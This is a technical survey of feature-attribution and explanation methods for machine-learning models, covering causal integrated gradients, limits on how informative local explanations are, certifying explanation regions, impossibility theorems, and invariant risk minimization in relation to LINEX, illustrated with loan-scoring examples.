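Biologists often know part of the causal graph beforehand. For instance, databases list many of the targets of transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on or off. But a cell has thousands of genes, too many for causal Shapley values. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds on integrated gradients, a faster method for models whose slopes are available. Integrated gradients moves all features in a straight line from a baseline to the case being explained. For each feature, it multiplies the model's slope at each step by the distance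 the feature moves in that step, then adds up the results.

Causal Integrated Gradients (CIG) splits each feature's movement into the part that its direct causes predict and the part that remains. The feature keeps the credit for the remainder, and its causes get the credit for the predicted part:

$$R_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha+\sum_{j}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

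Here $F$ is the model, $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and $j$ runs over the features that $i$ directly influences. $\partial x_i/\partial\alpha$ is the part of feature $i$'s change that its causes do not predict, and $dx_i/d\alpha$ is its total change. For the applicant whose score equals her salary, the salary moves from 0 to 1 and her education predicts 0.8 of this change, so the attributions are 0.8 for education and 0.2 for salary.

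Michiels and colleagues first tested CIG on random artificial graphs with 100 to 1,000 features, using a linear regression as the model. They calculated the true effect of changing each feature from the baseline to its actual value, and checked whether the attributions ranked the features in the same order. For root features, which have no causes in the graph, CIG's ranking was almost perfect, with causal Shapley values close behind. Integrated gradients without a graph did much worse. CIG also ran in minutes, compared with hours for causal Shapley values.

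The causal methods in this test received the true graph and the exact equations by which features influence one another, which is more than a real user would have. When Michiels and colleagues made CIG learn the equations from data, its results barely changed, but it still had the true graph. However, the test estimated causal Shapley values from only ten random orders for the smaller graphs and four for graphs with 464 or more features, so sampling noise may account for some of their disadvantage.

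Root features also suit CIG particularly well. In the lender's chain, the true effect is 0.8 for education and 1 for salary. CIG gives education 0.8 but salary only 0.2, so it ranks the two features in the wrong order by this measure. Averaged over all features, CIG still agreed with the true effects better than the other methods.

The second test used simulated cells with 2,548 genes, including 48 transcription factors. CIG received the simulator's own regulatory network and was better than every graph-free method at finding the factors that drove the cells' development. Causal Shapley values were too slow to include.

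The third test used real blood cells, for which the true graph was unknown. A neural network predicted from 6,941 genes whether a cell had been treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. Michiels and colleagues assembled an approximate graph from a public database and removed 3.3 per cent of its arrows to eliminate loops. They separately inferred which transcription factors respond to the treatment, then compared the attributions with that list. CIG ranked these factors higher than integrated gradients or DeepSHAP did (DeepSHAP is a fast Shapley method for neural networks). Its score on a statistical test of the ranking was two to three times theirs.

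A method that passes credit up the graph will tend to favour regulators regardless of the data. Michiels and colleagues therefore checked, in the simulated cells, that the attributions also followed each cell's own stage of development, which the graph alone could not reveal. In the blood cells, the two graph-free methods did better at another task, ranking the genes whose activity changed most after treatment. Most of those genes are downstream of the regulators, so a biologist looking for visible signs of the treatment would learn more from the graph-free methods.

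## The case that local explanations say little unless the model is known to be simple

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) doubt that most local explanations reveal much about the model. They assume an honest explainer who calculates everything exactly, so drawing more neighbours to reduce sampling noise would not answer their objection.

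### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues begin with the set of models that the reader of an explanation considers possible. Suppose a debt adviser knows only that the bank's model is a decision tree. After the bank returns a score of 0.42, the adviser can rule out every tree that would have scored the application differently. An explanation may also rule out trees that would have given the same score but a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation non-trivial if it rules out any further trees, and informative only if it makes the set of remaining models less complex.

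They measure this with Rademacher complexity, the ability of a set of models to fit pure noise. Pick $n$ applicants at random and flip a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model in the set whose scores best match the coin flips, and average the match over many repetitions:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Bigr]$$

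Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of models and $\sigma_i$ is the coin flip for applicant $x_i$. If the set contains a model for every pattern of coin flips, we can't infer anything about other applicants' scores from knowing that the bank's model is in the set.

An explanation can lower the complexity, as in this example of a straight line with one feature. The applicant is at $x=0$ with a score of 0, and the slope can be anywhere between −1 and 1. One other applicant is at $x=1$. If her coin shows +1, the line with slope 1 matches it perfectly, and if it shows −1, the line with slope −1 does, so the average match is 1. If the bank then reveals that the slope is 0.3, only one line remains. That line gives her a score of 0.3 whichever way the coin falls, so the average match drops to 0.

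Now suppose the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles. The function $0.3x+0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $0.3x$ by more than 0.001, yet its slope swings between −9.7 and 10.3. The reader can therefore learn almost nothing about the underlying line from the slope at the applicant's exact position. Whatever slope the bank reports, one can bend any model the reader had in mind slightly, in a tiny stretch around $x=0$, to give it that slope there without changing its score at $x=1$. The best match with the coin flips stays the same, so the explanation is uninformative.

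Repeating the score of 0.42 as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but trivial. So is any explanation that someone invents without looking at the model.

### What the reader has to know

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of explanation. A gradient explanation gives the model's slope in each feature at the applicant's position. An anchor combines a rule, such as "salary below €25,000 and more than two debts", with its precision, the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

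| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The slopes are bounded and change slowly, or the polynomial has bounded degree and coefficients |
| Marginal Shapley values | Any decision tree | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Any decision tree | The tree has a limited depth |
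| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Nothing further |
| Some input with a different decision | Any decision tree | The tree has a limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | – | Nothing further |

The result is less obvious for Shapley values than for gradients, because Shapley values depend on the model's scores over much of the data. They depend on those scores only through the average score and the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features vary continuously, a tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each sampled person, give that person any score, and use its other branches to produce the required Shapley values. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and if the sampled people take up all of them, none are left for adjusting the Shapley values.

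The same reasoning extends to LIME and LINEX, although none of these propositions concerns them. Each method fits its surrogate to the model's scores on perhaps 500 neighbours. If the features are continuous and the model may be any decision tree, the model could return those 500 scores on the neighbours and anything on other inputs.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation is only meant to give the reasons for one decision, not to help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that every practical method probes the model at inputs other than the applicant's. The model's behaviour at those inputs therefore shapes the explanation, and a good explanation should reveal something about that behaviour.

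A stronger reply is that their criterion is too strict. Most people would find it useful to learn that a bank refuses 99 per cent of applicants earning less than €25,000. Yet the criterion counts this anchor as uninformative if the tree may have any depth, because the tree's exceptions could fall on whichever applicants happen to be in the sample. The proofs also assume continuous features. On a form with only categories, like the medical survey used to test LINEX, many people give identical answers and the tiny boxes are impossible.

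The criterion is also too lenient, because any reduction in complexity satisfies it, however small. For example, a forest of 500 trees with depth 10 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 5,000, but nobody learns much from that limit. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation contains. They also cite evidence that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, so some complex models may change slowly enough for local explanations to be useful.

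### An explanation that holds across a region

Instead of restricting the model, one can add an assurance to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation $\mathcal E$ locally stable, with radius $r$ and rate $\delta$, if

$$\lVert \mathcal E(f,x)-\mathcal E(f,y)\rVert\le\delta\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$ within distance $r$ of the applicant. Their Proposition 9 covers all differentiable models whose slopes stay below some fixed bound. Over this set, a gradient explanation alone is uninformative, because the slope may still change abruptly right next to the applicant. A gradient explanation that comes with a valid $r$ and $\delta$ is informative for every model in the set and every applicant whose region lies inside the space of possible inputs.

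Suppose the refused applicant's score rises by 0.10 per extra €10,000 of salary at her current salary, and the bank guarantees that, within €20,000 of that salary, this slope changes by at most 0.05 for each €10,000 moved. After a raise of $h$ × €10,000 within that range, her score must lie within $0.025h^2$ of $0.42+0.10h$. A raise of €10,000 would put her between 0.495 and 0.545, which might fall short of the 0.50 threshold. A raise of €20,000 would put her between 0.52 and 0.72, so the bank would lend. Without the guarantee, the slope could turn negative just above her current salary.

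LINEX gives no such guarantee. It returns neither a radius nor a rate, and it compares slopes that each summarise a whole sample, so the slopes can agree even if the score reverses just outside the sample. In the jagged salary table, suppose one environment contained salaries of 29 and 31 thousand euros and the other contained 30 and 31. Both slopes would be positive, and LINEX would return 0.035 per thousand. But at 32 thousand the score is 0.41, lower than the applicant's score. The LINEX theorem determines which coefficient the algorithm returns, but does not limit the model's scores between or beyond the neighbours.

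Even perfectly stable LINEX attributions would not satisfy the conditions of Proposition 9. An explainer that gave every applicant the same attributions would be locally stable with $\delta=0$ but uninformative. Stability is informative in the proposition because it applies to gradients, which are the model's true slopes. For a surrogate, one also needs evidence that it is faithful to the model throughout the region.

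### Estimating the region by queries

In *Trust Regions for Explanations*, Dhurandhar and colleagues include LINEX among the methods that generally don't guarantee how stable or widely applicable their explanations are. The paper's method, Ecertify, can provide some evidence of this for any surrogate by searching for the largest box in which an explanation keeps a required fidelity. They define fidelity as one minus the gap between the model's score and the surrogate's.

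The simplest version draws $Q$ points uniformly from the part of each trial box it has not yet checked. Suppose the worst point in the box falls short of the required fidelity by at least $\varepsilon$. The probability of approving the box anyway is at most

$$e^{-QF}$$

where $F$ is the share of the queried region in which fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of its worst value. With 1,000 queries and a bad patch that fills 1 per cent of the region, the bound is about 0.005 per cent. If the patch fills only one ten-thousandth, the bound is 90 per cent, and the search will in fact miss the patch about that often. The tiny wiggles that worry Günther and colleagues can therefore escape. The user doesn't know $F$ and has to estimate it from the same queries, which may have missed the patch entirely.

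Two other versions concentrate their queries around random centres, and one of them then focuses on the centres where fidelity looks worst. This helps when there are thousands of features. Here too, knowing something about the model makes the explanation more useful, because Ecertify can approve a small region without any queries if the user knows a limit on how fast the model's score can change.

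Each trial box uses at most $Q$ queries, and the tests allowed ten boxes. With $Q$ at 1,000, certifying one explanation can thus take up to 10,000 queries, twice LIME's default and 20 times the most that LINEX used in its main tests. But on home-equity credit data with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues used about 80 per cent fewer queries than LIME by sharing certified explanations among applicants. They counted an applicant as covered if the top 60 per cent of her features, as ranked by LIME, lay inside the box, then checked that fidelity usually remained high enough.

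They also tested whether people inside a box would have received similar explanations of their own. On average, LIME's top five features overlapped with those of the certified explanation by 85 per cent inside the box and 77 per cent outside it, a modest difference. The fidelity threshold was only 0.75, so the surrogate could be wrong by up to 0.25. If it predicts 0.60 after a raise, the true score could be from 0.35 to 0.85, and the applicant still doesn't know whether the bank would lend. A stricter threshold would be more useful to her but would usually give a smaller box.

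### Attributions that have to add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a different result about methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so its attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. When the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method, in their sense, gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's function and distribution. SHAP, in its usual marginal form, and integrated gradients have both properties.

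Two invented banks that use only salary show the problem:

| Salary (thousand euros) | 20 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at bank A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Score at bank B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

For the woman who earns 30, the Shapley value of salary is 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08 at both banks, but a small raise would help her at bank A and hurt her at bank B.

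Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on a feature's attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling apart two local behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score. The result holds for any input, any feature and any two such behaviours. It assumes that the average used to compute the attribution includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model can take simple piecewise linear shapes there, as moderately large neural networks can. In statistical testing terms, the rule's specificity is at most one minus its sensitivity, which a coin flip also achieves.

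The theorem doesn't cover gradients, LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It doesn't cover LINEX either, because its attributions need not add up to the shortfall. Conditional and causal Shapley values are complete but not linear in this sense, because they can attribute part of the output to education when the model returns only salary.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might matter little for the models people train in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it. The accuracy of SHAP and integrated gradients was close to that of guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, possibly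 because those models were simple, but no method did well on images. These results support fitting the model locally, as LINEX does, over dividing a total among the features, although the experiments did not include LINEX.

They suggest asking a precise question and answering it with direct queries. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, one can vary the feature at random and see whether the score changes. If the score can change no faster than the feature, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detecting a feature that moves the score by 0.01 within a range of 0.05. For ten features that may change together, the same test needs roughly 20,000 queries for a 90 per cent chance. The test also depends on knowing how fast the score can change.

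*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently. No method can then produce rankings that are faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that they include every feature. This matters for a bank that retrains its model every month. The result does not directly limit LINEX, which seeks stability between nearby inputs of one fixed model.

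### Checking explanations without queries

An applicant who cannot query the model has to trust the bank's explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants could verify explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received, perhaps through a consumer group. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions in some region around the applicant. To check it, the group needs other applicants in that region.

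If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the number of cases the group needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no method of combining the data can avoid this growth in general, and that about this many cases are enough. A large consumer group could collect enough cases if each region covers a thousandth of applicants, but not if each covers a billionth.

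Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which accurate local explanations can cover only tiny regions. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model makes one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real loan data may allow far larger regions, and they think that anchors on tables with few features can be audited. SHAP falls outside their framework because its attributions do not correspond to any particular region.

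Ecertify avoids this obstacle by creating its own test cases inside the region, but it needs access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend giving an independent auditor more access than applicants have. A successful audit would show only that the explanations match the decisions, and a bank could still choose accurate explanations that mislead in other ways.

### Recent answers

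Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) had already offered defenders a way to accept such limits. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, they show that eight common methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the model with a simple function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. No method is best everywhere, so they advise choosing one that is faithful to the model where the user needs it to be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that attributions have meaning only relative to their assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The refused applicant would learn from a completed checklist how the bank obtained its numbers, but not how much her application could change before they stopped holding.

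Other researchers make claims about whole regions of inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, divide the input space into regions where the features have similar importance, calculate importance across each region, and use the result for an applicant's region to explain the decision about her. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify the stability of existing explanations. Earlier certificates required a heavily smoothed version of the model and were often too cautious to be useful. The new algorithm uses sampling, treats the model as a black box, and works with any attribution method.

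*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes the proposal closest to Proposition 9. It proposes certifying an explanation only where a lower bound on its faithfulness is high enough and an upper bound on its instability is low enough. Instability is the rate at which the explanation changes with the input, which Günther and colleagues write as $\delta$. The bounds are statistical and come from calibration on other cases, so they are weaker than a guarantee for every point around one applicant. However, an explainer that gives everyone the same stable but empty answer would fail the faithfulness requirement.

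In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) add a practical concern to the mathematical one. They argue that explanations often don't mean what a reader would expect, so interpreting them correctly takes expert knowledge that a refused applicant is unlikely to have. Like most of the sceptics now, they propose a remedy, in their case explanation cards.

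## Whether agreement between samples reveals causes

LINEX keeps a feature if its slopes agree across environments. Dhurandhar and colleagues took this idea from research in which agreement between data sets can identify causes. Those data sets are collected under different conditions and record outcomes, such as how much borrowers repaid. LINEX instead uses a model's scores, and its standard environments are two random samples from one neighbourhood.

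### Why causes have stable effects

Suppose salary affects how much borrowers repay, and repayment affects their later credit rating. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through an example with this structure. Each extra unit of salary adds one unit of repayment, each extra unit of repayment adds one unit to the rating, and random noise comes on top. There are two environments, say two regions. Salary and the noise in repayment both have a variance of 10 in one region and 20 in the other, while the noise in the rating always has a variance of 1. Predicting repayment by least squares gives these coefficients:

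| Features used | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary alone | 1 | 1 |
| Rating alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Salary and rating together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

The rating predicts repayment well because it is a consequence of repayment, but its coefficient differs between the two regions. Only the regression on salary alone has the same coefficient in both. If the rating agency started giving everyone the same rating, predictions based on ratings would fail, while those based on salary would work as before.

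Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this property to search for causes. They assume that in every environment $e$ the outcome follows

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e$$

where the coefficients $\gamma^*$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ never change, and the noise is independent of the features with non-zero coefficients. For linear systems without hidden common causes, they prove that the outcome's direct causes satisfy this condition if the environments differ only by interventions on other variables. The interventions may change salaries or ratings, for example, but not the way in which salary leads to repayment.

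Invariant causal prediction tests, for every possible set of features, whether the regression on that set is the same in all environments. Several sets may pass, so the method reports only the features common to all the passing sets. If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5 per cent of the time, the probability that every reported feature is a cause is at least 95 per cent.

In one gene-knockout experiment, the activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more when other genes had been switched off than in untouched cells, so the empty set of features failed the test. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The method could therefore report only YPL273W as a cause, and it would report nothing if a set without that gene also passed.

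The method is designed to be cautious. With only one environment, nothing can differ between environments, so even the empty set of variables passes the test and the method reports no causes.

### From testing sets to playing a game

Invariant causal prediction has two practical drawbacks. It has to test every set of features, which means about 4.3 billion sets for 32 features, and it requires the noise in the outcome to be the same everywhere. In the example with the two regions, the noise in repayment differs, so the method would reject even the set that contains only salary.

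Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, doesn't need equal noise. It looks for a transformation $\Phi$ of the features such that a single predictor $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. In the lending example, the right transformation deletes the rating and keeps salary. In photographs of cows and camels, it would ideally delete the green or sandy background and keep the animal's shape.

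This search is hard because every candidate transformation requires a separate optimisation in each environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) recast it as a game between the environments, but did not guarantee that the players would reach an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues then left out the transformation and limited each player's coefficients, which guarantees an equilibrium. LINEX adapts this game. Theorem 2 of Ahuja and colleagues has the same formula as Theorem 1 in the LINEX paper, in which a coefficient is zero if its optima have opposite signs and otherwise equals the optimum nearer zero. Theorem 2 has slightly weaker assumptions, since only features whose optima differ between environments have to be uncorrelated with the rest.

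Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for recorded outcomes, this formula can bring the coefficients closer to the causal ones. Suppose each unit of salary raises repayment by one unit, and family wealth, which is missing from the records, affects both savings and repayment. Wealth is unrelated to salary, and savings have no effect on repayment, so the causal coefficients are 1 for salary and 0 for savings. If wealth and independent noise each contribute a variance of 1 to savings, the least-squares coefficient of savings is half the effect of wealth on repayment.

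| Effect of wealth in regions A and B | Coefficient of savings in A and B | Game | Regression on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 | Between 0.2 and 0.6 |
| −0.4 and 1.2 | −0.2 and 0.6 | 0 | Between −0.2 and 0.6 |

Their Proposition 4 covers many systems of this kind, in which hidden common causes affect several features that are uncorrelated with one another. Apart from exceptional mixtures of the two data sets, the game's coefficients are closer to the causal ones than a pooled regression's are. The game's coefficients equal the causal ones if every misleading feature has coefficients of opposite sign in the two environments. If the signs agree, as in the first row, the game only shrinks the misleading coefficient.

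### A test with one cause and one effect

Ahuja and colleagues also tried the game on a cause and an effect of the outcome, which Proposition 4 does not cover. The noise in the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2.0 in the other.

| Method | Coefficient of the cause | Coefficient of the effect | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained game | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
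| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Pooled regression | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The game came very close to the truth, mainly because one environment had so little noise. The pooled coefficients are what one would expect if each unit of the outcome added about one unit to the effect. In that case, least squares gives about 0.96 for the cause and 0.04 for the effect in the quiet environment, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the noisy one. The coefficients add up to 1 in both environments, so the players differ only in the effect's share. The game ends at the smaller share, which is the one from the quiet environment.

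By the same reasoning, the game should do badly on the regions with variances of 10 and 20. The rating's share is 0.91 in one region and 0.95 in the other, so the game would return coefficients of 0.09 for salary and 0.91 for the rating. These are almost the reverse of the causal coefficients, even though the two regions differ by exactly the kind of intervention the theory requires.

In larger tests with ten features, with and without hidden common causes, the game was the best method or close to it when there were more than 400 samples. The noise again differed greatly between environments, by a factor of ten in standard deviation.

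### Where invariant risk minimization fails

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear relations, IRM finds predictors that remain valid in new environments, but only if the environments it learns from are numerous and diverse enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a classification problem with unlimited data from each environment, IRM succeeds only if there are more environments than features whose relation to the outcome varies. With two environments, it can handle only one such feature.

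Unstable features can add up to something that looks stable. For example, a credit model might use two features with equal noise. In environment A, people who repay score on average 1 point higher than defaulters on the first feature and 3 points higher on the second. In environment B, the gaps are 3 and 1. The sum of the two features differs by 4 points in both environments, so it passes the stability test of invariant risk minimization (IRM), and using it improves the predictions. In a third environment with gaps of −1 and −3, people who repay would score 4 points lower on the sum than defaulters, and the model would treat them as the greater risk.

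For nonlinear relations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly optimal under IRM's objective and agrees with the ideal predictor on almost all the training data. In environments that differ enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor trained on the pooled data. If the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough in those environments, it is wrong in at least about 97 per cent of cases.

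The usual way of running IRM causes further errors. To avoid the nested optimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty that checks only whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would improve them in some environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that predictors can pass this check without being stable. They simplify a test in which a program must tell low digits from high ones and the digit's colour is a misleading clue. The digit's shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time. Its colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

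| Predictor | Squared-error loss in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Shape only, which exact IRM finds | 0.18 |
| Trained on pooled data | 0.28 |
| IRM with the simplified check | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The simplified version of IRM relies on colour even more than pooled training does. Adding training environments would not help if colour matched the label more than 72 per cent of the time in all of them, whereas exact IRM needs only two different environments here. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images with these proportions, the simplified version did about as badly as pooled training, not worse. It did clearly better than pooled training in the original test by Arjovsky and colleagues, where colour was the stronger clue.

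Even exact IRM can fail on small samples, because estimates from finite data never agree perfectly. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by shifting the proportions in three environments by half a percentage point or less. The method with the simplified condition then found no useful stable predictor and always predicted zero when the condition was strictly enforced. The constrained game tolerates such errors because it requires only that the signs agree, but it therefore also keeps unstable features whose signs happen to agree, such as the rating in the two-region example.

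Later work has extended IRM to new settings. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) takes a causal approach to nonlinear relations and notes that IRM's original guarantee depends on how diverse the environments are. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies IRM's principle to learning without labelled outcomes.

### Scores instead of outcomes

In LINEX, the outcome is the score that the black-box model computes from its input features. No hidden variable can influence both a randomly chosen salary and the score, and no feature can be an effect of the score. LINEX therefore lacks the two sources of misleading correlations that IRM is meant to remove.

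Querying the model is also an experiment, because someone who changes the salary on an application and resubmits it has intervened on the model's input. If the score changes and nothing else on the form was changed, salary is a cause of the score. With a deterministic model, establishing this takes only two queries and no comparison of environments. LIME's neighbours are interventions in the same sense.

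Comparing environments shows whether a feature's slope is constant. If the score is a linear function of the features, every environment gives the same slopes, however it was sampled. Even a small sample gives them exactly if the surrogate has an intercept and there are enough distinct neighbours, because the scores contain no noise. Slopes therefore differ only if the score is nonlinear or the model's answers vary randomly, as those of language models often do. Small samples make the differences larger because each one covers different parts of the curve.

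A feature can thus be a cause of the score and still get zero from LINEX, as with the applicant's salary and its jagged scores. Conversely, someone who reads the attributions as causes of repayment could mistake an effect of repayment for a cause. Suppose the bank uses the pooled regression from the test with one cause and one effect, whose coefficients are 0.34 for the cause and 0.67 for the effect. LINEX would get these same slopes in every environment and return them. The game reduced the effect's coefficient to 0.05 when it was given recorded outcomes. With only the model's scores as input, the result correctly measures how strongly the model uses the effect, but it includes no information about outcomes.

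Something like confounding can still occur if the explainer uses realistic neighbours and a short explanation. Suppose the model uses both salary and savings, which are correlated among real applicants, and the limit on the total size of the coefficients removes savings from the surrogate. The coefficient of salary then includes part of the influence of savings, so it differs between environments where the correlation differs. Here, disagreement between environments is a sign that the attribution is misleading. LIME-style random noise makes the features independent, so the problem disappears in large samples.

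### Two samples from one neighbourhood

Arjovsky and colleagues write that two random subsets of a large data set are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. The bootstrap samples that LINEX normally uses are much like these subsets. Invariant causal prediction would usually return no causes when given two such subsets, because the empty set of features would pass its invariance test.

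LINEX does return attributions in this situation, but with enough neighbours they are the ordinary ones. As the number of neighbours grows, the least-squares optima of the two samples approach the same vector $w^*$. In the first turn of the game, one environment moves the sum to $w^*$. The other then finds nothing left to correct, and the game ends. If the limits on the coefficients play no role, LINEX returns

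$$w=w^*$$

which is the least-squares surrogate fitted to the whole neighbourhood. Ahuja and colleagues prove this for any two environments with equal optima, even if the features are correlated. The result has no more causal meaning than a LIME explanation fitted to the same neighbours without a penalty.

With fewer neighbours, the two samples are more likely to disagree by chance. Suppose a feature's slope would be 0.1 with unlimited neighbours, and estimates from the available number are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate then has a 16 per cent chance of being negative, and two independent estimates have opposite signs with a probability of 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27 per cent. Four times as many neighbours would halve the standard deviation and reduce the probability of opposite signs to about 4 per cent.

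Bootstrap samples share the base set's sampling error. If each sample's own error is equally large, the probabilities are as follows:

| Number of neighbours | Opposite signs, independent samples | Opposite signs, bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 27% | 25% |
| 4 times as many | 4% | 11% |
| 16 times as many | Below 0.01% | 0.4% |

A debt adviser with a small query budget might therefore see LINEX drop a feature that reappears when the adviser pays for more queries, even though the model has not changed. Dropping the feature was still sensible, because the scores available then were too few to establish the direction of its effect. Used this way, LINEX filters out attributions that rest on too little data, much as a significance test does.

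This filter has the most effect in very small neighbourhoods. For the main results on the iris flowers, Dhurandhar and colleagues used ten neighbours per explanation. A bootstrap sample of ten contains on average 6.5 different neighbours, and the program has to estimate four coefficients from them. For the medical survey they used 500 neighbours, so chance alone should produce far fewer disagreements for any given feature.

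### Environments that can detect a bend

Environments of different widths can disagree however many neighbours there are. Let $x$ be the distance from the applicant's salary in some convenient unit, and suppose her score changes by $x-x^3/3$. The score rises with salary up to $x=1$ and falls after that. If the neighbours are normally distributed around her with variance $s^2$, the least-squares slope is the average of the slopes at all the neighbours:

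$$\mathbb E\,[1-x^2]=1-s^2$$

A variance of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.5, and a variance of 2 gives a slope of −1. Dhurandhar and colleagues used these two variances for their artificial surface with a cliff. With one environment at each variance, LINEX gives salary an attribution of zero. With two large bootstrap samples from the same neighbourhood, it gives 0.5 if the variance is 0.5 and −1 if the variance is 2.

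Varying the width of the neighbourhood can miss a change in the slope's sign. Suppose the score changes by $x+x^2/2$, where $x$ is the difference from the applicant's salary. The slope is then $1+x$, which is negative for salaries more than one unit below hers. Because the neighbours lie symmetrically around her, the average slope is 1 at every width, and LINEX would report it as stable. Fitting the neighbours below and above her salary separately would work better here. With a variance of 2 and an intercept in each fit, the slopes are about −0.55 below and 2.55 above, so LINEX would drop the feature.

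Splitting the neighbours like this is also valid under invariant causal prediction. Peters and colleagues show that one may divide a single data set by any variable that is not an effect of the outcome. Every field on the application comes before the score, so none can be an effect of it. Dividing the neighbours by their scores would break this rule.

Dhurandhar and colleagues make a limited claim, presenting the features that LINEX finds as stable. They note that earlier methods assume environments that ideally correspond to different interventions, whereas LINEX has to create its own. They think more varied environments, which they leave to future work, may lead to features that are "causal" (their quotation marks) to the local decision.

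## Whether the explanation describes the model or the world

A field on a loan form can change the model's score without affecting whether the applicant repays. An explanation could describe how the score changes when the form changes, how the score would change if the applicant's life changed, or how her features relate to repayment. Researchers disagree about causal graphs in large part because they want to explain different things.

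### The form and the person

Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true features from the values that someone enters into the model. The applicant's actual salary may influence whether she rents. The salary on the form doesn't influence the housing field, which keeps whatever value someone typed there. The entered values are the only causes of the score, so setting some of them is an intervention that leaves the others unchanged. If $T$ is the set of fields that the explainer fixes and $\bar T$ the set of remaining fields, then

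$$\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues can compute it without knowing how salary and housing influence each other in the world, so they need no causal graph beyond the arrows from the fields to the score. Heskes and colleagues use the same do-notation for causal Shapley values, but they intervene on the person, so the person's other features may change too.

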